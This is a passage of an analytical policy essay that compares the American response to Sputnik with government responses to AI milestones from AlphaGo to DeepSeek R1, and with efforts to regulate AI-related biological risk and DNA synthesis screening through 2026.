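Politicians reacted within a day. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to be president, called the launch proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's thrift. Time's *The Race to Come* pointed out that the same Congress had recently cut the defence budget by about $2 billion despite the president's pleas. *Life* magazine ran an article titled "The Case for Being Panicky".

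Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, writes that only the word "hysteria" begins to capture the mood, and compares the effect on public opinion with that of Pearl Harbor. *Response to Sputnik*, another historical account, calls "hysteria" too strong and prefers "concern and apprehension". Some of the concern was reasonable. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), completed within two weeks of the launch, concluded that American prestige had suffered badly and that allies were worried about the military balance.

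### What the polls found

The public was calmer than its representatives. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records the survey figures that the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed at a Washington seminar in October 1958. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. Afterwards, Gallup found that only half of a sample in Washington and Chicago saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65% thought the country could launch its own satellite within thirty days of the Soviet success. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% believed the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was level or ahead.

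The pollster Claude Robinson questioned people in the days after Sputnik and added data after Explorer 1. About 95% had heard of the Soviet satellite, but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. Only 39% agreed that Eisenhower had failed to provide the necessary leadership. Robinson ran the Opinion Research Corporation, so these results probably come from its polling and are not independent confirmation of it.

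But Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and long-distance rockets, according to American Heritage. This is consistent with the other polls, since a person could believe that and still expect the United States to recover.

Eisenhower's approval ratings are poor evidence of a Sputnik panic. Gallup recorded 79% approval in January 1957, and Time magazine reported 63% for July, so much of the decline came before the launch. Approval was 57% in November, but in September he had sent federal troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation, which also cost him support. His rating reached its low of 49% in April 1958, during a recession, and later recovered to 61%.

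Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". Politicians had judged the public mood from newspapers, whose writers were more alarmed than their readers. If that is right, a demonstration can change policy without frightening most voters, as long as legislators believe most voters are frightened.

### How the alarm became law

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, did the most to keep attention on the subject. His hearings on missiles and satellites opened on 25 November and included testimony from 73 witnesses. He seems to have been sincerely worried, but he was also a likely candidate for president in 1960. He kept the hearings in his own subcommittee and out of the full committee, where his rival Symington wanted them. *Time* noted that Johnson had been demanding spending restraint as recently as that summer.

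Eisenhower's first institutional step, on 7 November, was to appoint James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. He also moved a committee of outside scientists into the White House. Killian attended cabinet and National Security Council meetings. He and his colleagues had told Congress for years that the armed services neglected basic research and duplicated each other's work, so they had a programme ready.

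Many of the policies adopted after Sputnik had been planned before the launch, as the policy-window account would predict. The education act is the clearest case. Eisenhower had wanted federal money to build classrooms, but fights over desegregation had blocked it in Congress. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and the president had decided before Sputnik to promote mathematics and science teaching instead. Folsom's plan went to Congress in January 1958 as a four-year programme costing $1.6 billion. The House replaced its 10,000 annual scholarships with student loans, which Eisenhower preferred. Vanguard had been delayed by its low priority and the choice of a new rocket, and American schools had little to do with it. But 69% of the people in Robinson's survey blamed science education for the country's position in missiles, so the plan addressed what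 voters saw as the problem.

The idea behind ARPA also predated Sputnik. In 1954 a House committee had recommended that the secretary of defense run his own programme of basic research. McElroy became secretary five days after Sputnik and proposed a central agency the following month. The armed services opposed it. In December the Air Force set up a rival space directorate, which McElroy forced it to withdraw, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff formally refused to agree to the new agency. Sputnik gave McElroy and the president a reason to overrule them.

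The Gaither report shows that a ready plan and a frightened Congress may still not be enough. Eisenhower appointed the Gaither committee in April 1957 to study a $40 billion proposal for bomb shelters. The committee went well beyond that, and in November it warned that Soviet missiles might leave American bombers almost completely vulnerable by 1959. It recommended 600 long-range missiles instead of the planned 80, and an extra $3–5 billion a year for its most urgent measures. The report leaked in December.

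Eisenhower asked whether the panel meant to impose controls on the American economy. He told his advisers that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole plan regardless of its effect on people. He feared that permanent mobilization would turn the country into a "garrison state". The report, Sputnik and Democratic claims of a missile gap together raised the defence budget by about $2 billion. This was a large concession from Eisenhower, who thought the money unnecessary, but it was much less than the panel had asked for.

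NASA fits the account less well, because the administration settled on a civilian agency only after the launch. As late as 4 February 1958, Eisenhower wanted the Defense Department to keep all space work, and told Republican leaders, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" Members of Congress proposed giving space work to the Atomic Energy Commission or to a new Department of Science and Technology. According to NASA's history of its founding, Killian's advisers thought that a new agency would take too long to build, that the Atomic Energy Commission knew nothing about space, and that military control would bring secrecy. They preferred to enlarge the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian research body dating from 1915. Eisenhower accepted this on 5 March. Congress passed the final bill in July, after Johnson had won a space council to set policy and offered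 to let the president chair it.

The policy window stayed open for the nine months this took, probably because bad news kept arriving. Sputnik II followed a month after the first launch, and then came Vanguard's failure and the Gaither leak. On 15 May, with the NASA bill before Congress, the Soviet Union launched a third satellite, weighing 2,926 pounds, and the House passed the bill on 2 June. A single satellite might have produced little more than hearings. NACA's existing laboratories and staff also helped, because Congress did not have to create an agency from scratch.

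### What the government centralized

The reforms mainly decided which part of the government would be in charge of American rocketry. They did not take rockets away from private owners, since the armed services already paid for almost all of it and decided what to build, often through contractors. The country's spending on missiles had grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

| Work | In charge in October 1957 | In charge after the reforms |
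|---|---|---|
| Aeronautics laboratories | NACA | NASA, from October 1958 |
| Vanguard | Navy | NASA, from October 1958 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Caltech, under Army contract | Caltech, under NASA contract, from December 1958 |
| Von Braun's rocket team | Army | NASA, from July 1960 |
| Reconnaissance satellites | Air Force | ARPA from 1958, then back to the Air Force |
| Atlas and Titan missiles | Air Force | Air Force |

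NASA began with 8,240 staff, of whom 8,000 came from NACA. Its budget was about $340 million, compared with roughly $100 million for NACA, but part of the increase was money already assigned to military space projects. ARPA started with $520 million, also drawn partly from existing programmes. It soon lost its civilian space work to NASA and most of its military space work to the armed services, and its budget fell to $186 million before growing again. *The Sputnik surprise*, a history by ARPA (now DARPA), lists weather satellites and von Braun's early booster among the projects the agency passed to NASA.

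Some of these transfers changed little. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) ran the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose engineers had built Explorer 1, for the Army. When NASA took over the contract, Caltech remained the manager and the employer, although the laboratory now worked mainly on exploring the Moon and planets instead of on weapons.

Von Braun's team in Huntsville, Alabama, moved to NASA later because the Army was reluctant to lose it. ARPA's first director had declined to take over either group, partly because he was advised that running laboratories would burden a small agency. In 1960 several thousand people in Huntsville, most of whom already worked for the federal government, became NASA employees. They later directed the development of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon.

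Private companies gained from the change. Contractors at first worried that ARPA would build its own laboratories and compete with them, but McElroy kept it small and had it buy research mostly through the services. NASA also spent most of its budget outside the agency. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one of the Saturn V's three stages. NASA set the specifications and the schedule, which is state direction of the work, the fifth step on the scale of control. But rocket companies had already worked on those terms for the Army, Navy or Air Force before Sputnik.

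### A commercial use appears

The government had to decide how to treat communications satellites once a private company had a service to sell. AT&T developed the Telstar satellite with its own money and paid NASA to launch it in July 1962. Telstar relayed live television across the Atlantic. AT&T already dominated the telephone business, and many members of Congress did not want it to control satellites as well. A group of senators went further and argued for public ownership because taxpayers had funded the rockets. They filibustered the satellite bill until the Senate voted to cut off debate.

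The Communications Satellite Act, which President Kennedy signed on 31 August 1962, created a private corporation, Comsat. Telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half of its voting shares, and the public could buy the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. NASA would launch Comsat's satellites for payment, and the Federal Communications Commission would regulate the company. AT&T could share in the profits but not run the international satellite system it had hoped to build. The act was a considerable government intervention in a business, though well short of nationalization.

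### How lasting was the change?

*...The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), by the historian Walter McDougall, makes the strongest case that Sputnik transformed the American state. McDougall uses "technocracy" to mean a system in which the state funds and manages technological change for its own purposes. In his view, the Soviet Union built the first one. In *The Genesis of Sputnik*, a chapter on the Soviet side, he calls technology perhaps the least appreciated part of Stalin's legacy. The United States had mobilized science in wartime, but after Sputnik it came to accept permanent mobilization in peacetime. Eisenhower tried to limit this, but Kennedy and Johnson embraced it and extended the belief in large, managed programmes from space to social problems.

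Federal budgets give this argument some support. Annual spending on military, nuclear and space research rose from under $5 billion in 1959 to more than $13 billion in 1964, about twice what the late-1950s trend would have produced, but it barely grew for the rest of the decade. The steepest increases also followed Kennedy's 1961 decision to send astronauts to the Moon, made weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in orbit, so Sputnik alone cannot account for them.

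Other historians find more continuity. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the vast majority of Americans did not panic and that "elite voices" created the crisis, some because they saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable. He also stresses that the president had given missiles high priority before the launch. Robert Divine thinks time vindicated Eisenhower's refusal to take extreme measures, but faults him for failing to persuade people that they were safe. Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, rejects the habit of judging Eisenhower's space policy solely as a response to Sputnik.

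These views can be combined, since Mieczkowski's evidence concerns the public mood and policies of the 1950s, while McDougall describes what the government had become by the mid-1960s. The public could have stayed calm while Congress set up institutions that a later president used on a far larger scale. NASA and ARPA both still exist. But the government's commitment to rockets was already growing fast before October 1957, and Sputnik seems mostly to have accelerated and reorganized it.

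### The analogy taken literally

If AI strictly followed the Sputnik pattern, the shift would begin with a foreign success, such as a Chinese model that visibly outperformed American ones. Congress would hold hearings, and the president would bring a prominent scientist into the White House. The government would fund universities, research and technical education. A new civilian agency would take over existing AI programmes from several departments and draw most of its staff from existing bodies. Frontier labs would stay under their existing owners and win large contracts on terms like those NASA set for its suppliers, though a lab with enough other customers could turn the contracts down.

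The comparison is weakest on ownership. In 1957 no American company was selling satellite services, and the government was already the main buyer of large rockets, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to take a successful product away from its maker. AT&T's position in 1962 was closer to that of today's labs. If Congress followed its treatment of AT&T, it might require a lab to share a strategically important service with competitors, or put the service in a separate company with some directors chosen by the president. Shareholders would still own the business, but the lab that developed the technology could lose control of how it was sold.

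## AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 2016–2025

By the time governments began to worry about AI, private companies already owned the leading systems. Several of these alarmed officials between 2016 and early 2025. China reacted to AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. The United States reacted to the chatbot ChatGPT and the stronger model GPT-4, and both countries reacted to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

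### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

Go has far more positions than chess, and in 2015 many specialists thought a computer was about ten years from beating a top professional. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Given those expectations, this was a capability jump as well as a demonstration. More than 280 million people in China watched the games online, according to the media scholar Gabriele de Seta. In May 2017 AlphaGo went to Wuzhen, near Shanghai, and beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, in all three games. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) reported that Beijing blocked live coverage.

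On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the economic targets:

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
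| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. Ding (2018) calculated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the first target alone meant a tenfold increase in three years.

The Wuzhen match probably did not prompt the plan, though popular accounts often credit it. John Kerry, a former US secretary of state, said the match "lit a fire under China" and that Xi Jinping announced China's ambition not long afterwards, according to the NZ Herald. But officials completed the plan on 8 July, six weeks after Ke Jie lost, which is very little time for several ministries to agree on a document. Ding also notes that in February 2017, three months before the match, the government added a proposal called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to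 its list of science megaprojects, a status that brings substantial funding.

The 2016 match is a better candidate. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) reprints a New York Times article in which two professors who had advised the government on AI said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians and was a sort of Sputnik moment. This is the most direct evidence available, but Ding and Axios both take the "Sputnik moment" label from the same article, so they are not independent evidence for it. As advisers to a large research programme, the professors may also have had some interest in presenting it as the answer to a national shock.

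Other evidence does not depend on the two professors. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) reports Ding as saying that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose sharply after the 2016 match. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, quotes a publication from the Central Military Commission's operations centre, which argued within months of the match that AlphaGo had shown AI's enormous potential in military command. But Kai-Fu Lee, an investor whose book helped to popularize the comparison with Sputnik, wrote in a passage de Seta quotes that the buzz "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

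But Baidu searches rose in a similar way later in 2016, when the Obama administration published three reports on AI. Elsa Kania, a researcher on Chinese military technology, told a writer for the Boston Global Forum that the reports got more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese readers wrongly took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a national strategy. Some of the reports' ideas later appeared in Chinese plans. The reports may therefore have mattered about as much as AlphaGo did.

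China had also started planning before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its "Made in China 2025" and "Internet Plus" programmes date from 2015. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, but officials drew it up to carry out a State Council opinion from the previous year, according to CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes China's 2017 AI plan as the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and saw AI as a way to stay relevant.

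China would probably have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps a later and less ambitious one. The match made the ministry's existing proposals more urgent, much as Sputnik did for the American education bill. South Korea's reaction is easier to attribute to the match, because its government promised about 1 trillion won ($860 million) for AI research within days of Lee Sedol's defeat.

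### Targets, money and favoured firms

Creemers compares the Chinese plan to a list for Santa, with many wishes and little on how to achieve them beyond spending money. Much of the money came from local governments. Beijing did not disclose a total, but CNAS estimated national and local spending at tens of billions of dollars, and at least two regional governments promised 100 billion yuan each. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund in June 2017, a month before the plan.

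In November 2017 China's science ministry named four companies to an AI "National Team" and assigned each a field: smart cities to Alibaba, self-driving vehicles to Baidu, medical imaging to Tencent and voice recognition to iFlytek. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reports that none of these initiatives was new, and that officials seemed keen to take credit for work the companies had begun on their own. By 2020 the ministry had set up 15 such national platforms, according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020).

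"Market-dominant" was one of the plan's four basic principles, and under it companies were to choose their own technical approaches. Assigning fields to companies is a light form of state direction, step 5 on the scale of control, and most of the rest is public spending, which does not belong on the scale. China responded to a foreign company's success with AlphaGo mainly by helping its own companies. Ding describes a central government seeking more influence over large technology firms, through Communist Party committees inside them and "special management shares", but does not connect this with AlphaGo.

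### From ChatGPT to an executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it refined technology that OpenAI had been selling to developers for more than two years, so people were surprised mostly because so many more of them could now try it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a clearer advance. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model scored around the bottom tenth.

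President Joe Biden saw roughly the same AI capabilities as the public. In early April 2023 he watched in the Oval Office as an aide prompted ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling on New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song. Jeremy Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* reports that the president was "wowed". Biden also saw AI-generated images of himself and his dog, according to Good Morning America, and discussed AI with Barack Obama over lunch in June. Scientists briefed him on more useful applications, such as modelling extreme weather. At Camp David he watched a Mission: Impossible film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Fortune (2023) reported that Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said Biden "saw plenty more to worry about".

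In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to have their models tested before release. On 30 October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) presents the order as a response to growing public anxiety about AI.

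The 2023 executive order's passages on discrimination and privacy continued work from the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which the White House had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But the duty on AI developers to report to the government was new, and it seems unlikely that it would have been introduced in 2023 without ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The reporting duty

The order applied this duty to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

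Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models and did not cover those already on sale. Officials counted operations because a company knows that number before training starts, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. However, computing is only a rough guide to capability, and engineers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it.

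Congress had only begun to debate AI, so Biden's order had to rest on existing law. He used the Defense Production Act to impose the reporting duty. The Mercatus Center, a research centre sceptical of regulation, argued that this stretched the Act too far, because earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production problems. Defenders could reply that the Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and that the duty only required companies to provide information. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

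The order was step 1 on the scale of control and a response to the success of American companies. It let officials learn that a dangerous model was coming but gave them no power to delay it. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not completed it when Donald Trump returned to office.

### Repeal and the ratchet thesis

Trump revoked the order, which had lasted just under fifteen months, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to PPC Land, the new administration described it as "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI".

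A well-known theory suggests something more durable. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grows during wars and depressions and then shrinks, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. Agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, courts accept powers they would once have rejected, and the public gets used to the agencies and their powers. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, a wheel that turns easily one way and resists turning back. Nuclear power fits the pattern well, since licensing and secrecy outlasted the government's full monopoly.

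The repeal of Executive Order 14110 counts against a simple version of the thesis, in which emergency powers always outlast the emergency, because the technology that had prompted the order was still advancing quickly. The order probably fell because it had little protection. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission were backed by statutes, budgets and thousands of employees. The duty to file reports also had few defenders, since the companies had to do the work and the public could not see the benefit.

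Higgs's actual claim is harder to refute, because he expected only an incomplete retreat. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute after Biden's order and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The institute survived under the Trump administration, which renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The Defense Production Act is itself left over from the Korean War, and Congress has renewed it many times. The Cairo Review essay argues that Biden's order also established the principle that the state may demand to see into frontier models and large computing clusters.

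Trump's order of June 2026 brought back early access, this time as a voluntary measure, which PPC Land calls a full circle. The order only modestly supports the ratchet, because it followed a new scare that might have produced it even if Biden had never signed his. A better test would be a control that Congress wrote into law, followed by several years without a scare. American AI policy has not yet had either.

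### DeepSeek R1 and Washington

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download R1's weights. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the underlying model, V3, cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out salaries, earlier experiments and buying chips.

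Investors took a week to react. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. Investors reasoned that if a small Chinese laboratory could build such a capable model with so few resources, American companies might not need all the chips they had planned to buy.

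R1 was a striking demonstration, but it probably did not reflect a sudden advance. The cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling steeply for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 was roughly in line with that trend and that American companies were achieving similar savings. He was not neutral, since he was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, but the general trend is well documented. The surprise was mainly that a Chinese company had got there so soon. Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik fits in this respect, perhaps better than he intended, because the United States could have launched a satellite first.

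R1 also exposed a weakness in the Biden order that Trump had just revoked. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, around a thirtieth of the reporting threshold, so an American company could have built the same model without having to report it.

Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Navy, NASA and several states, including Texas and New York, told employees not to use DeepSeek for work or on official devices. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut nearly all AI trade and research ties with China, but Congress did not pass it. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Members of Congress had asked for this after R1, though officials had already been considering it. In July, about three months after the restriction began, the administration agreed to let sales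 resume.

None of these measures placed an American lab under tighter control. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing regulations that might slow American companies, and assigned CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Washington treated R1 as a reason to compete harder, so the case does not reach even step 1 for American labs. A race model would predict this response, but Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order long before DeepSeek was a topic in Washington, and would very likely have deregulated without it.

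### What China did with its own success

The Chinese government noticed DeepSeek before Wall Street investors did. On the day R1 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, joined experts and business people at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. On 17 February Liang was among the executives who met Xi Jinping. Local governments, hospitals and state-owned companies hurried to announce that they were using DeepSeek's models.

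The attention also brought restrictions. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and had handed over their passports. It also reported that officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet its managers. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might give away secrets. In August the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

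These accounts depend largely on unnamed sources, and the details may be wrong. If they are broadly right, China had reached step 5, state direction, with its most successful lab within about two months of R1's release. The travel limits do not fit the scale neatly. They restrict people to protect knowledge, as secrecy rules do, yet DeepSeek continued to publish its weights, and its researchers described R1 in Nature in September 2025. Beijing seems to have worried more about losing the engineers than about foreigners reading their papers.

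China had already moved quickly to regulate AI after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, but Chinese companies rushed to build their own versions. In August 2023, more than two months before Biden's order, China began to require a security assessment and registration for AI services that could influence public opinion. This was step 2, one step further than Washington went that year. However, China was mainly concerned about politically unacceptable content, and less about dangerous capabilities.

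### Why steer instead of seize?

By June 2026 China's leading labs were still commercial companies. The Cairo Review essay finds no evidence that they had become deeply involved in military work, while Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. American analysts often describe the Chinese labs as effectively nationalized, but the essay calls this description incomplete and uses the term "state steering" instead.

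A government usually takes over a company to make it do something it would otherwise refuse to do. The Chinese state can generally get companies to comply without taking them over. It decides which models they may launch and reviews their security and data handling. State-owned enterprises are important customers and build large computing centres whose capacity officials can allocate. The Party also gives companies instructions that never become public rules. China's latest five-year plan adds government purchasing of computing services and national monitoring of how computing power is used. If officials can already influence a lab's products, customers, chips and staff travel, owning its shares would give them fairly little extra control.

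Nationalization could also do harm. The best AI engineers can find work elsewhere, sometimes abroad, and many joined young private companies because these pay well and leave them alone. The essay argues that a nationalized lab might fall behind if it lost such people or had to wait for officials to approve its experiments, even with privileged access to state computers. Chinese policy documents emphasize pay, movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that officials are somewhat aware of this risk. The same objection applies when the state heavily steers a lab without nationalizing it. An engineer who has to hand over a passport may regret joining a successful lab, and others may hesitate to join one.

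The essay describes several conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- a lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance
- a model contributes to a serious security or political incident
- war or a crisis over Taiwan breaks out
- an American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities
- leading labs come to rely on foreign capital or on computers outside the state's reach

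The fourth trigger is a capability demonstration by a rival, which the essay suggests may be the most important. Even after such a demonstration, the essay predicts tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any formal takeover. The United States has fewer of these informal tools, so a president who wanted the same influence over a lab might need to use a formal legal power much sooner.

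## AI in chemistry and biology, 2022–2026

AI in chemistry and biology is one of the clearest tests of whether alarming demonstrations reliably bring state control, because since 2022 researchers and AI companies have published several results that bear on weapons able to kill very large numbers of people. Governments responded mostly by regulating the trade in synthetic DNA and the scientists who buy it. By late 2026, no US federal rule required a frontier lab to test a model for biological dangers before releasing it.

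### A drug-discovery model proposes poisons

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that a model they normally used to look for medicines had proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. As the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but not how toxic the proposed molecules were.

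Government scientists were among the first to hear of the work, because the company had done it for a conference on new technologies organized by Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The paper then got wide press coverage, but there is no public sign that any government restricted drug-design software because of it. In October 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the White House about biosecurity risks from AI, though the paper may not have prompted her letter. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists the letter among US policy actions on synthetic DNA.

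Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The order set no separate threshold for chemistry, and the reporting requirements ended when Trump revoked the order.

### Warnings from the labs

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards were meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. The model had done so well on Anthropic's tests that the company could no longer rule out the danger.

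OpenAI took a similar step two months later, on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. This was the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent as able to do research, use websites and run code. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had announced new safeguards and a biodefence summit for July. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice such help. OpenAI still trained it to refuse suspicious requests and set up expert review and monitoring.

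Neither company had shown that a beginner could make a weapon, so officials had no event to react to and had to rely on each company's judgement about its own product. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested frontier models under voluntary agreements, which gave some officials independent evidence.

Trump's AI Action Plan came out six days after ChatGPT agent, too soon to be a response to it. According to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological security, the plan acknowledged that AI might soon create new risks from biological weapons and recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for them. It also proposed that institutions with federal research money buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, but none of these measures was binding on the AI labs.

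### Gaps in DNA screening

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online. Many suppliers check the customer's identity and compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins into thousands of variants that screening software failed to recognize.

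The team worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to develop patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page about the study. The repairs were made privately before publication, much as researchers do with software flaws, and no regulator had to step in. In a second test, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported. The designs existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows whether the proteins would have worked. Horvitz (2026) later found, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, that two of four patched tools could reliably detect fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Upgrades improved the other two.

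A month before the Science study, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University had reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team had excluded human and animal viruses from the training data. The result was public from the start, and no restriction on genome-design models followed. Anyone can download Evo 2, one of the most capable of these models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3% of specialized biological AI models have any safeguards.

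### Stronger evidence in 2026

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives a would-be attacker beyond what the internet and textbooks offer. The studies that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues review suggest that uplift has grown. In a 2024 RAND Corporation exercise, teams with language models wrote attack plans no more viable than those of teams without them, but the models dated from 2023. By February 2026, another study had found that novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Evidence from real laboratories is thinner. A 2025 trial found results consistent with better practical skills, but it had only ten participants.

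In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, could give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the models fell short of the next level, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. In an exercise with a beneficial purpose, pairs of general biologists used the models to write laboratory plans, which expert graders rated as good as or better than those of specialist teams. One task took a pair about 16 hours, and the graders estimated that it might otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

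### Rules for scientists and DNA suppliers

In an open letter of 4 June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to regulate another industry, by making DNA suppliers screen their orders. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organize the letter and presents it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as an attempt to shift the burden.

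The White House issued two policies in the following months. In July it stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the ban mostly exempts purely computational work, even the design of new agents. An interagency group will monitor AI in biology.

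The second policy, of 5 November, covers synthetic DNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its terms. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides and report any that raise concern. Violators can lose access to federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It imposes reporting and limits on access, steps 1 and 3 on the scale of control, on a business that supplies laboratories, but places no duty on the companies that train AI models.

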